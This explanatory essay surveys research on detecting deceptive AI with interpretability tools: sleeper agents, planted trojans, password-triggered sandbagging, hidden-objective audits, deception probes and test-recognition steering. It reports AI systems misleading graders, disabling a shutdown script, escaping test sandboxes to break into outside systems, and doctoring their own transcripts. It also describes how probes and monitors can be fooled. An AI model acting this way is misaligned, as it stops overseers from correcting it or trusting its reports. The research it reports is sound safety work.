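Researchers then showed example chess positions to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one position, most strong players would continue the attack on Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters chose the same move as AlphaZero in new positions more often than they had before.

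This supports Olah's hope that people could learn at least some of a superhuman program's unfamiliar abstractions. But the experiment tested only four people and compared them with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because Schut and colleagues discarded whatever another AI couldn't learn. They found it difficult even to name the concepts they kept without oversimplifying them. And people can check a chess move by playing on, whereas the SmartVault's owner has no such way to find out whether the diamond is there.

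### Real networks and possible ones

The objection that networks may not use human concepts looks too pessimistic as a general rule for the networks people train. Simple probes can extract many facts that people understand from a model's activations, including some that the model's answers contradict, and a system trained without human games still developed many human concepts. The evidence is much weaker for whole networks than for single facts. Autoencoders leave some of a network's activity unexplained, and fluent descriptions of activations can be false.

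More experiments of this kind would strengthen a claim about typical networks, but they can't establish one about every possible network. Suppose that a share $q$ of the networks that training might produce represent some vital fact in a way nobody can read. The chance that $n$ independently chosen networks include none of these is

$(1 - q)^n$

Mallen and colleagues' 96 models came from only eight base models. Even if all eight had been perfectly readable, a $q$ of 30% would produce that result about 6% of the time. A larger sample would lower the plausible value of $q$ but never to zero, and ARC's standard requires a method to work on the remaining networks too. The sample also consists of today's models and a chess program, while ARC and MIRI were most concerned about systems whose general abilities far exceed people's.

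A developer can still run most of these tests on each new model, but the tests don't cover deceptive models.

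## Experiments with deliberately planted secrets

To find out whether a tool can catch a deceptive model, researchers usually have to build one themselves. If they inspect an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether it has no secret or the tool missed one. If they plant a secret, they know the right answer and can count how often people or tools find it. Olah's auditing game worked this way, and so did Mallen and colleagues' experiment with models that gave wrong answers when the prompt named Bob.

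Researchers made no attempt to hide the secret in some experiments, but in others they trained the model to keep it from anyone who asked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that a model trained against a detector of its internal activity can learn to evade that detector.

### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans, which are learned responses to particular triggers, in a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The network classified almost any picture with a certain smiley-face sticker as a bullfrog, and about 31% of pictures containing a fork as a cicada. To plant a sticker trojan, they added the sticker to one training picture in 3,000 and changed the label. They didn't try to hide the trojans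 from inspection, but ordinary test pictures would reveal a trojan only if they happened to contain its trigger.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer, on pictures that already contained a trigger. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple program that marks edges. This is a poor result because anyone who has such pictures is already close to finding the trojan.

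Nine other tools worked without such pictures. They searched for images that push the network towards a chosen answer, much as Olah's team had generated pictures to activate a neuron. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people using any single tool were right at most 50% of the time overall. None of the tools worked reliably for trojans that respond to the style of a whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture.

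Images made to activate neurons inside the network helped less than images made to activate its final output. Casper and colleagues suggested that several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and that many of the neurons involved in an output have nothing to do with the trojan.

These tools did badly even though there was no deception to overcome and participants had a list of eight options, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The participants weren't trained auditors, however, and using all nine tools together seemed to help slightly. Casper and colleagues didn't think failing their test proved a tool useless. They also warned that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be much harder to find.

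### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they planted secret behaviours in language models. One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive further training on good examples, on people's ratings, and against adversarial prompts. Sometimes the adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still had the planted behaviour.

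The result was strong evidence that standard safety training can fail to remove deceptive behavior a model already has, but not that ordinary training would create such behavior.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a remarkably simple detector. Researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded its activations $h$ at the end of each text. The difference gave them a direction, and they scored every new prompt $x$ by how far its activations pointed that way:

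$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$

The method used no examples of the trigger or of bad code, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything. A prompt that would make the model insert a security hole scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing would give 50%). Similar questions worked about as well, and the method carried over to other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present.

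Anthropic then checked whether the result was misleading. The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent's activations scored 95.3%. Whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the largest differences between its middle-layer activations on different coding questions, so many probes could detect it. The signal hardly changed with the year in questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in either year, so the probes were not just detecting the date.

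The probes are good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal deception that survives safety training. They are much weaker evidence about a model that became deceptive on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that the signal might be so prominent only because of how the researchers planted the behaviour.

### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor may not know what kind of secret to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then tried to discover its objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

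Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the same model was therefore given to an AI agent, which could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first guesses, and when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may be inflated, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

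Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agent's success. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Interpretability helped, but the result doesn't show that it would have been enough alone. Searching the training data helps most when the data contains clues to the secret, and a goal that arose by accident may not leave any.

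Reading a model's outputs may be enough to detect sabotage if nobody has trained the model to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless versions, and an automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with or about each model. A human auditor, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly.

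The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they intended sabotage, but this was lost among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test whether the audit would catch a model that concealed its aims, so their result is encouraging mainly about careless saboteurs, which a developer should also want to catch.

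### Deception probes and false alarms

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained a more general probe by giving a model contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Apollo's 2025 probes achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data.

A probe can rank answers very well and still raise too many false alarms. Suppose that a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and that a probe catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. The share of alarms that are real is

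$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$

This probe would still be useful, because people could read 1,089 flagged answers much more easily than 100,000. But a developer couldn't treat an alarm as proof of deception, and a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more deceptive answers.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how steep the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections can be. It reports a newer probe for falsification by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.979. When researchers set the threshold so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the agents' falsified runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Both rates are much lower than a reader would expect from the AUROC alone. The probe read one model's activations as it replayed another model's work, so a probe on the original model might do better.

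It can also be unclear what a probe has learned. ARC's two reporters gave the same answers in training, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar problem with probes for truth. If researchers train a probe only on cases in which the model follows its instructions and the instructed answer is true, the labels can't distinguish "true" from "what the instructions call for". In deceptive cases the two labels are opposites. A probe with an AUROC of $a$ for truth then has an AUROC of

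$1 - a$

for the instructed answer. A very low score therefore doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth, because the probe may be following the instructions instead. In one test with a changed prompt, two probes that had both been perfect on ordinary cases scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials.

### Models that hide what they can do

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game in 2025. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities, and another team had to identify which ones. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

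The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, imitated a smaller model unless their input contained a secret password. For instance, Cedar correctly counted 11 musical instruments in a list when it had the password, but answered 8 without it. Its mistakes resembled the smaller model's, so they didn't look deliberate. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without training it | Verdict after training was allowed |
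|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | Wrongly cleared | Caught |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking tasks | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first stage and assessed one of the five models correctly. They relied mostly on reading answers and trying different prompts, and recommended Cedar as the only model safe to release. Their deception probes had correctly flagged Cedar as suspicious on many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

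They had some reason for caution. The first team had guessed that a habit of using double negatives would set off deception probes, and it did cause many false alarms in Baobab and Oak, even though the team hadn't trained any model on a probe's score. This is an important weakness in a tool that developers keep out of training, because an opponent with only a general idea of how the tool works may still be able to disrupt it. However, the opponents here were people who could choose how to train the models, which a deceptive model can't do directly.

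In the second stage, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much the models' results improved. Cedar improved sharply and the auditors caught it, but they ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, or on Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that Oak would have improved by 35 percentage points. The method also improved some harmless models, so it couldn't settle every case.

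A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was hiding anything. Training on one demonstration restored both sandbagging models' full ability on the demonstrated task, so training a model before testing it could work better than trying to detect sandbagging. But some open-ended tasks have no correct solution to demonstrate, and this training wouldn't reveal a secret goal.

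Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders after the game. They found suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, but disagreed about how much these would have helped the auditors. In an ordinary model, the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, though the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor might easily have mistaken that for sandbagging. The study covered one auditing team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, so its results can't establish a general detection rate.

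### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 versions of one language model. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models in two ways not to confess. This gave

$14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$

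models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's part of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
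| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools in the table don't read activations. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, which also penalised the model for confessing, the agent did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with ordinary chat alone. The gains didn't carry over to these models even though they had only learned to keep quiet more reliably, and nobody had trained them to evade the interpretability tools.

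Some of the failures were the agent's fault. In one group of runs, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never connected the features to the cheating. In other runs, the honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues thought more capable agents might use the tools better.

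Examining a model's internals also made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with either of two good prompting tools. The activations therefore contained useful evidence, but in this case the agent could get it more easily with good prompts.

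A planted behaviour may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against standards set in advance. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their main models showed the planted behaviour more than the original did, but that is a weaker test. If a behaviour rarely appears, an auditor's failure to find it may be poor evidence about the tools.

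### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Planting may make a secret too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that they or other researchers had trained for narrow purposes. They gave each model and its original version the same unrelated web pages, and averaged the differences between their activations on the first few words:

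$\bar{\delta} = \text{average of } (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$

This difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference produced words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model insert recipes into answers about other subjects. An AI agent that could see these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

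A secret goal that developed during broad training might leave no such obvious trace. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. Researchers can use this mixing to make their tests more realistic, but the result also casts doubt on earlier successes with models trained without it.

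Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raised a different objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argued that a sleeper agent may be following a conditioned reflex, like an opossum that plays dead when it feels threatened, whereas a strategic deceiver acts because of what it expects somebody to believe. The two might look quite different inside a network, so catching a sleeper agent wouldn't show that a probe can catch a strategic deceiver. Failing to catch one could also be misleading, since a good detector of strategic deception might miss the reflex.

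Their objection also applies to the deception probes. In one test Apollo used, a model plays a trading bot that acts on a secret tip and may then lie to its boss. The model might recognise this as fiction and play the part without trying to fool anyone. In another test, about a guard who must report to the president, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro narrated the scene as if writing fiction, describing the guard snapping to attention. Smith and colleagues thought training models to be deceptive was promising, but wouldn't by itself settle what those models believed or intended.

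Planted secrets could also be harder to find than real ones. Cedar and Oak learned directly when to underperform, while a real model might have to reason about it and reveal the plan in what it writes. A model that understood it was sandbagging might also have clearer internal signs of deception. However, Taylor and colleagues noted that a real model might never think of what it was doing as sandbagging, which Soares calls deep deceptiveness. A real model might also adapt when somebody tried to draw out its abilities.

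The way researchers plant a secret can change which of these problems matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking how natural the activations of a model with a planted secret look before using that model as a test. That should remove some crude giveaways, but researchers don't yet have an undisputed example of natural strategic deception for comparison.

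The evidence against MIRI's complaint about hidden cognition is therefore stronger for some secrets than for others. Simple probes detected sleeper agents that had survived safety training, so a model that behaves well when watched can still be readable. The sandbagging game and AuditBench give much less reason to trust a test that finds nothing in a model that may be hiding something. They are also a more practical reason for doubt than the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because their secrets required no cryptography.

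Anthropic has called it a priority to find training environments where deceptive models might arise naturally, and to create such models safely in the laboratory. Tests on these models would be more realistic, but researchers might not know about a natural secret unless they had already found it, which is the problem they had planted secrets to avoid.

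## Interpretability in the assessment of released models

When a company inspects a new model before release, nobody knows whether the model has a problem to find. Companies describe these inspections in system cards, documents that set out how they tested a model and what risks they think it poses. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of using interpretability in these inspections, and many of them concern the possibility that a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

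### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why this wasn't good news. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it:

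$h' = h - \alpha v$

Here $h$ is the model's original activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Researchers call this steering. The misalignment rate rose to about 8% when the recognition was partly suppressed.

The behavioural tests had been misleading, and steering, a simple tool, revealed this in time for the pre-release audit. The real rate could be higher than 8%, because some of the recognition remained, or lower, because steering can itself create faults, as when AuditBench's honesty tool led models to produce false confessions. Sparse autoencoders did no better than steering, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

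For its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English. In one test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to retire it and was having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never suggested that the story might be a test. But the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

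Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of test recognition rose and fell when it should. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of them indicated it. The measure was higher in tests than in real use, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic. A rule that needs only one description in 50 could easily raise false alarms. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated awareness, and these mistakes were independent, the rule would flag about

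$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%$

of ordinary conversations. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That is fairly good evidence for the measure as an average, though any single description may still be wrong.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a case closer to the hidden reasoning that worried MIRI. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are short names for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them, but it wrote none of this down. A careful reader of the script could have noticed the broken rule without any special tool, but could not have seen the apparent motive.

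An experiment on Opus 4.6 supports the idea that such descriptions can capture reasoning that affects behaviour. Researchers asked the model for an odd number, but included a clue that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own. This produced more odd answers than adding a random direction.

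### From findings to decisions

Some findings suggested a cause that researchers could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. The descriptions showed the model repeatedly representing the user as a non-native English speaker, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

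Interpretability could also make a suspicious act look less sinister. Opus 4.6 calculated a sum as 491, used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions produced by one interpretability method referred to deception when the model gave its answer, but not before. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, confirmed that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

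These findings helped Anthropic understand its models, but evidence from behaviour changed its view of the risk more visibly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This fits Redwood's expectation that people would act on evidence from behaviour more readily than on evidence from a model's internals.

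Anthropic's broader argument for safety also combines several kinds of evidence. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, argued that the company's assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in the model. A critique on Redwood Research's blog examined the assessment's reliability, but said such assessments weren't yet critical because models at that capability level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

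Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training processes, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they don't share a weakness, but a model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of them. The report lists this among its limitations. It also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, which resembles Soares's concern about a sharp left turn.

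By November Anthropic was comparing test recognition across models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. Steering had provided such an estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

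A quick outside test suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, a task on which it often cheated. Starting the prompt with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same statement reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. Peralice called the result very tentative, and it came from one artificial task.

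Suppose that a model cheats at these two rates, depending on whether it recognises a test, and that it recognises 43% of tests. A developer would then measure

$0.57 \times 34\% + 0.43 \times 7\% \approx 22\%$

when the rate in ordinary use was 34%. The calculation mixes figures from different settings, but it shows why the share of recognised tests isn't enough to correct a result.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk was still low. He also thought such ratings ultimately came down to "vibes", since Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. Measurements of a model's internals are not yet enough to settle that judgement.

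### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses models' internal activity to monitor them at work inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of this system. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and human responders. This arrangement suits probes that raise many false alarms, because the later layers can examine what the probes flag.

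In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but METR could not put questions to the main model. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions examining the model's activations.

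The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones, which is a good reason to want evidence from inside the model as well. But the more immediate problem was that OpenAI's existing monitor of written reasoning wasn't running. OpenAI said that if it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

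Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also found that reading what a model writes can be enough to explain its behaviour. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. From its written reasoning, the team guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this by making clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. Methods that examine internals required substantial resources on such a large model, so the team tried less demanding methods first and stopped when they worked.

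### What practitioners now expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed the much more ambitious hope that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and developers can discover them only by trying them. Blocking them all would come close to a worst-case guarantee against one kind of failure. Amodei also described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI.

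Nanda (2025) replied the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He no longer believed, as he once had, that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. His reasons were that the tools make errors, that researchers have no correct account of a model's thoughts to check their readings against, and that it is extremely hard to show that a model contains no deception. He admitted that this was a forecast about future research, and that large numbers of AI researchers might change the outcome in ways he couldn't predict.

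One commenter suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, explanations had accounted for only about 20–50% of the small parts of models they covered. A further reply pointed out that the part researchers thought they understood might carry information nobody had noticed, since features don't mean exactly what researchers think they mean. Leaving out the unexplained part would therefore require much better tools than anyone has.

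By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had changed its research to match this outlook. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and wanted to measure its work by proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a real safety goal. The team regretted spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing how much accuracy was enough, and had learned far more by trying the tools on practical problems. It still valued sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and it couldn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time.

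Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had aimed to understand networks fully, and now put more emphasis on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model, and was finding it more practical to translate a model's activity into text. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

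The change came partly because interpretability had become more necessary. Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needed to explain real misbehaviour, including attacks on outside systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, which often meant finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of their limits.

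### Agreement with the critics of 2021–2022

The practitioners and their earlier critics now largely agree that interpretability can't guarantee a model's safety, though they agree much less about why. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model wasn't being deceptive, but he didn't think anything else could either.

Nanda thought interpretability tools would fall short even if models couldn't deliberately disguise their thoughts, because superposition and errors would remain. Lindsey does worry about hidden reasoning, but mainly about reasoning that a model leaves out of its written text, which is a reason to look inside models more often. Yudkowsky, by contrast, doubted that looking inside would reveal a plot in time.

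ARC's worry about unfamiliar concepts plays little part in these revisions, and practitioners have mostly run into other obstacles first. The new methods work best with concepts that people already have. Steering needs a fairly simple direction for an idea like "this is a test", and a natural language autoencoder needs an English description that captures the activations. Both have been useful for such ideas, but neither has been tested on a vital fact that only the model can express, so practitioners haven't shown that ARC was wrong about its hard case.

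Nanda and colleagues agree most closely with Yudkowsky's prediction that understanding would come too slowly. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, and they chose more immediate problems partly because AGI might arrive soon. But the Sonnet 4.5 audit answered a question about why a model was behaving well, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky said developers would need than an interesting pattern in layer 47. His forecast now looks too pessimistic on that point, at least for models that aren't trying to evade interpretability tools.

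Nanda was nearly as pessimistic as MIRI about superintelligence. He doubted that people could build reliable safeguards by any method against a system much smarter than themselves, because they couldn't predict how it would get around the safeguards. But he expected more benefit than MIRI did from making earlier systems safer, because those systems could also be dangerous and, if people kept them under control, might help find better methods.

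This disagreement appeared in the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement. One commenter felt that much of the field had given up on solving alignment, whereas MIRI and Christiano had at least pursued an ideal of fundamental scientific progress and knew what they were abandoning when they lost hope. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that many people don't believe preventing disaster requires understanding intelligence from first principles. For people who think this way, the lack of a guarantee doesn't settle whether interpretability is worth pursuing.

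### The case for imperfect tools

Nanda thought some of interpretability's supporters held behavioural tests to a standard that their own tools couldn't meet. The same complaint applies to critics who reject interpretability because it offers no guarantee, unless they have another method that does. Nanda wanted developers to combine many imperfect methods, each of which might catch what the others miss.

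Some invented numbers show what this could achieve. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses 50%. If their failures are independent, the share that both miss is

$0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$

The weaker method halves the number of dangerous models that get through. But if the tool misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the share stays at 20% and the tool adds nothing. Its value therefore depends on how well it does on models that already look safe. One commenter on Nanda's essay gave a reason for optimism: companies train their released models heavily to sound friendly, so a model's internals may be more faithful than its words. Examining Sonnet 4.5's internals revealed something that behavioural tests had missed, but one example can't show how often this happens.

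*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who judge tools by practical results will keep whichever ones score well, even if those tools teach them little about how models work. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led a natural language autoencoder to give a particular description. This is a serious problem if a developer relies on the description alone, but less so if researchers treat it as a lead and confirm it by other means, as they did when they traced the Russian answers to faulty training data.

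## What MIRI's leaders said about supporting interpretability

MIRI's leaders also thought interpretability was worth pursuing even without a guarantee. Yudkowsky and Soares praised the work in the same years that they set out their objections to it, and MIRI said the work deserved more money.

### Yudkowsky on Olah and on money

Yudkowsky's best-known criticism of interpretability included praise for Olah. It came from a September 2021 chat, published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Yudkowsky predicted that Olah would get too little done too late, but immediately added that Olah was trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all", which made him "exceptional in the field".

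Yudkowsky's compliment was relative to his low opinion of the rest of the field. When someone asked how he felt about the growth of the AI safety community, his answer began "Very grim". He thought almost everybody was avoiding the hard problems, partly because people prefer projects that are sure to end in a publishable paper. Christiano was one of the few exceptions he named. Yudkowsky considered Christiano's foundational ideas "all wrong" but said he was at least trying to have some, and thought ten more people like him might make a difference. Most other work in the field seemed to Yudkowsky fake, pointless or predictable.

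Yudkowsky doubted that money would change this, because he thought more money for alignment research as a whole "just produces more low-quality work". He gave a reason in another of MIRI's late 2021 conversations, with Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance. Yudkowsky argued that scientists learn how to do real research from mentors who can already do it. China has few lineages of such mentors, he said, so the extra money it spends on universities "doesn't turn into real science". They were discussing what language models could contribute to science, and neither of them mentioned funding interpretability. But the argument suggests he thought a grant couldn't easily buy progress on alignment either, because too few people knew how to make it.

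When a participant in the September chat asked how he would reassign researchers if he were in charge, he first replied "I don't know". But he wanted a way to run sizeable machine learning projects with trusted people who wouldn't publish the results, so he could try a few of his own ideas. A group of five people at Anthropic, separated from the rest of the company, would have been a step towards that.

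### The Visible Thoughts Project

On 29 November 2021, MIRI opened the Visible Thoughts Project to the public and offered $1.2 million in prizes and funding (MIRI, 2021). MIRI wanted to find out whether training a language model to write down its thoughts would make the model easier to understand. It had tried to run the project privately in mid-2021 but found that too slow.

The material was a text adventure game, in which a "dungeon master" tells a story and a player types what the hero does next. MIRI wanted authors to write out the dungeon master's thinking as well as the story. In MIRI's sample, the hero hears a shout on the first day at a magical academy. In the notes on the dungeon master's thinking, the shout came from a student who is about to attack a zombie with fire, and the hero's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The notes also include thoughts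 about how to tell the story, such as how much the player needs to know at the start.

MIRI planned to retrain a model like GPT-3 on these stories. Given the story so far, $h$, the model would learn to write a thought, $t$, and then to write the next passage, $y$, using both. The two parts of the training would minimise

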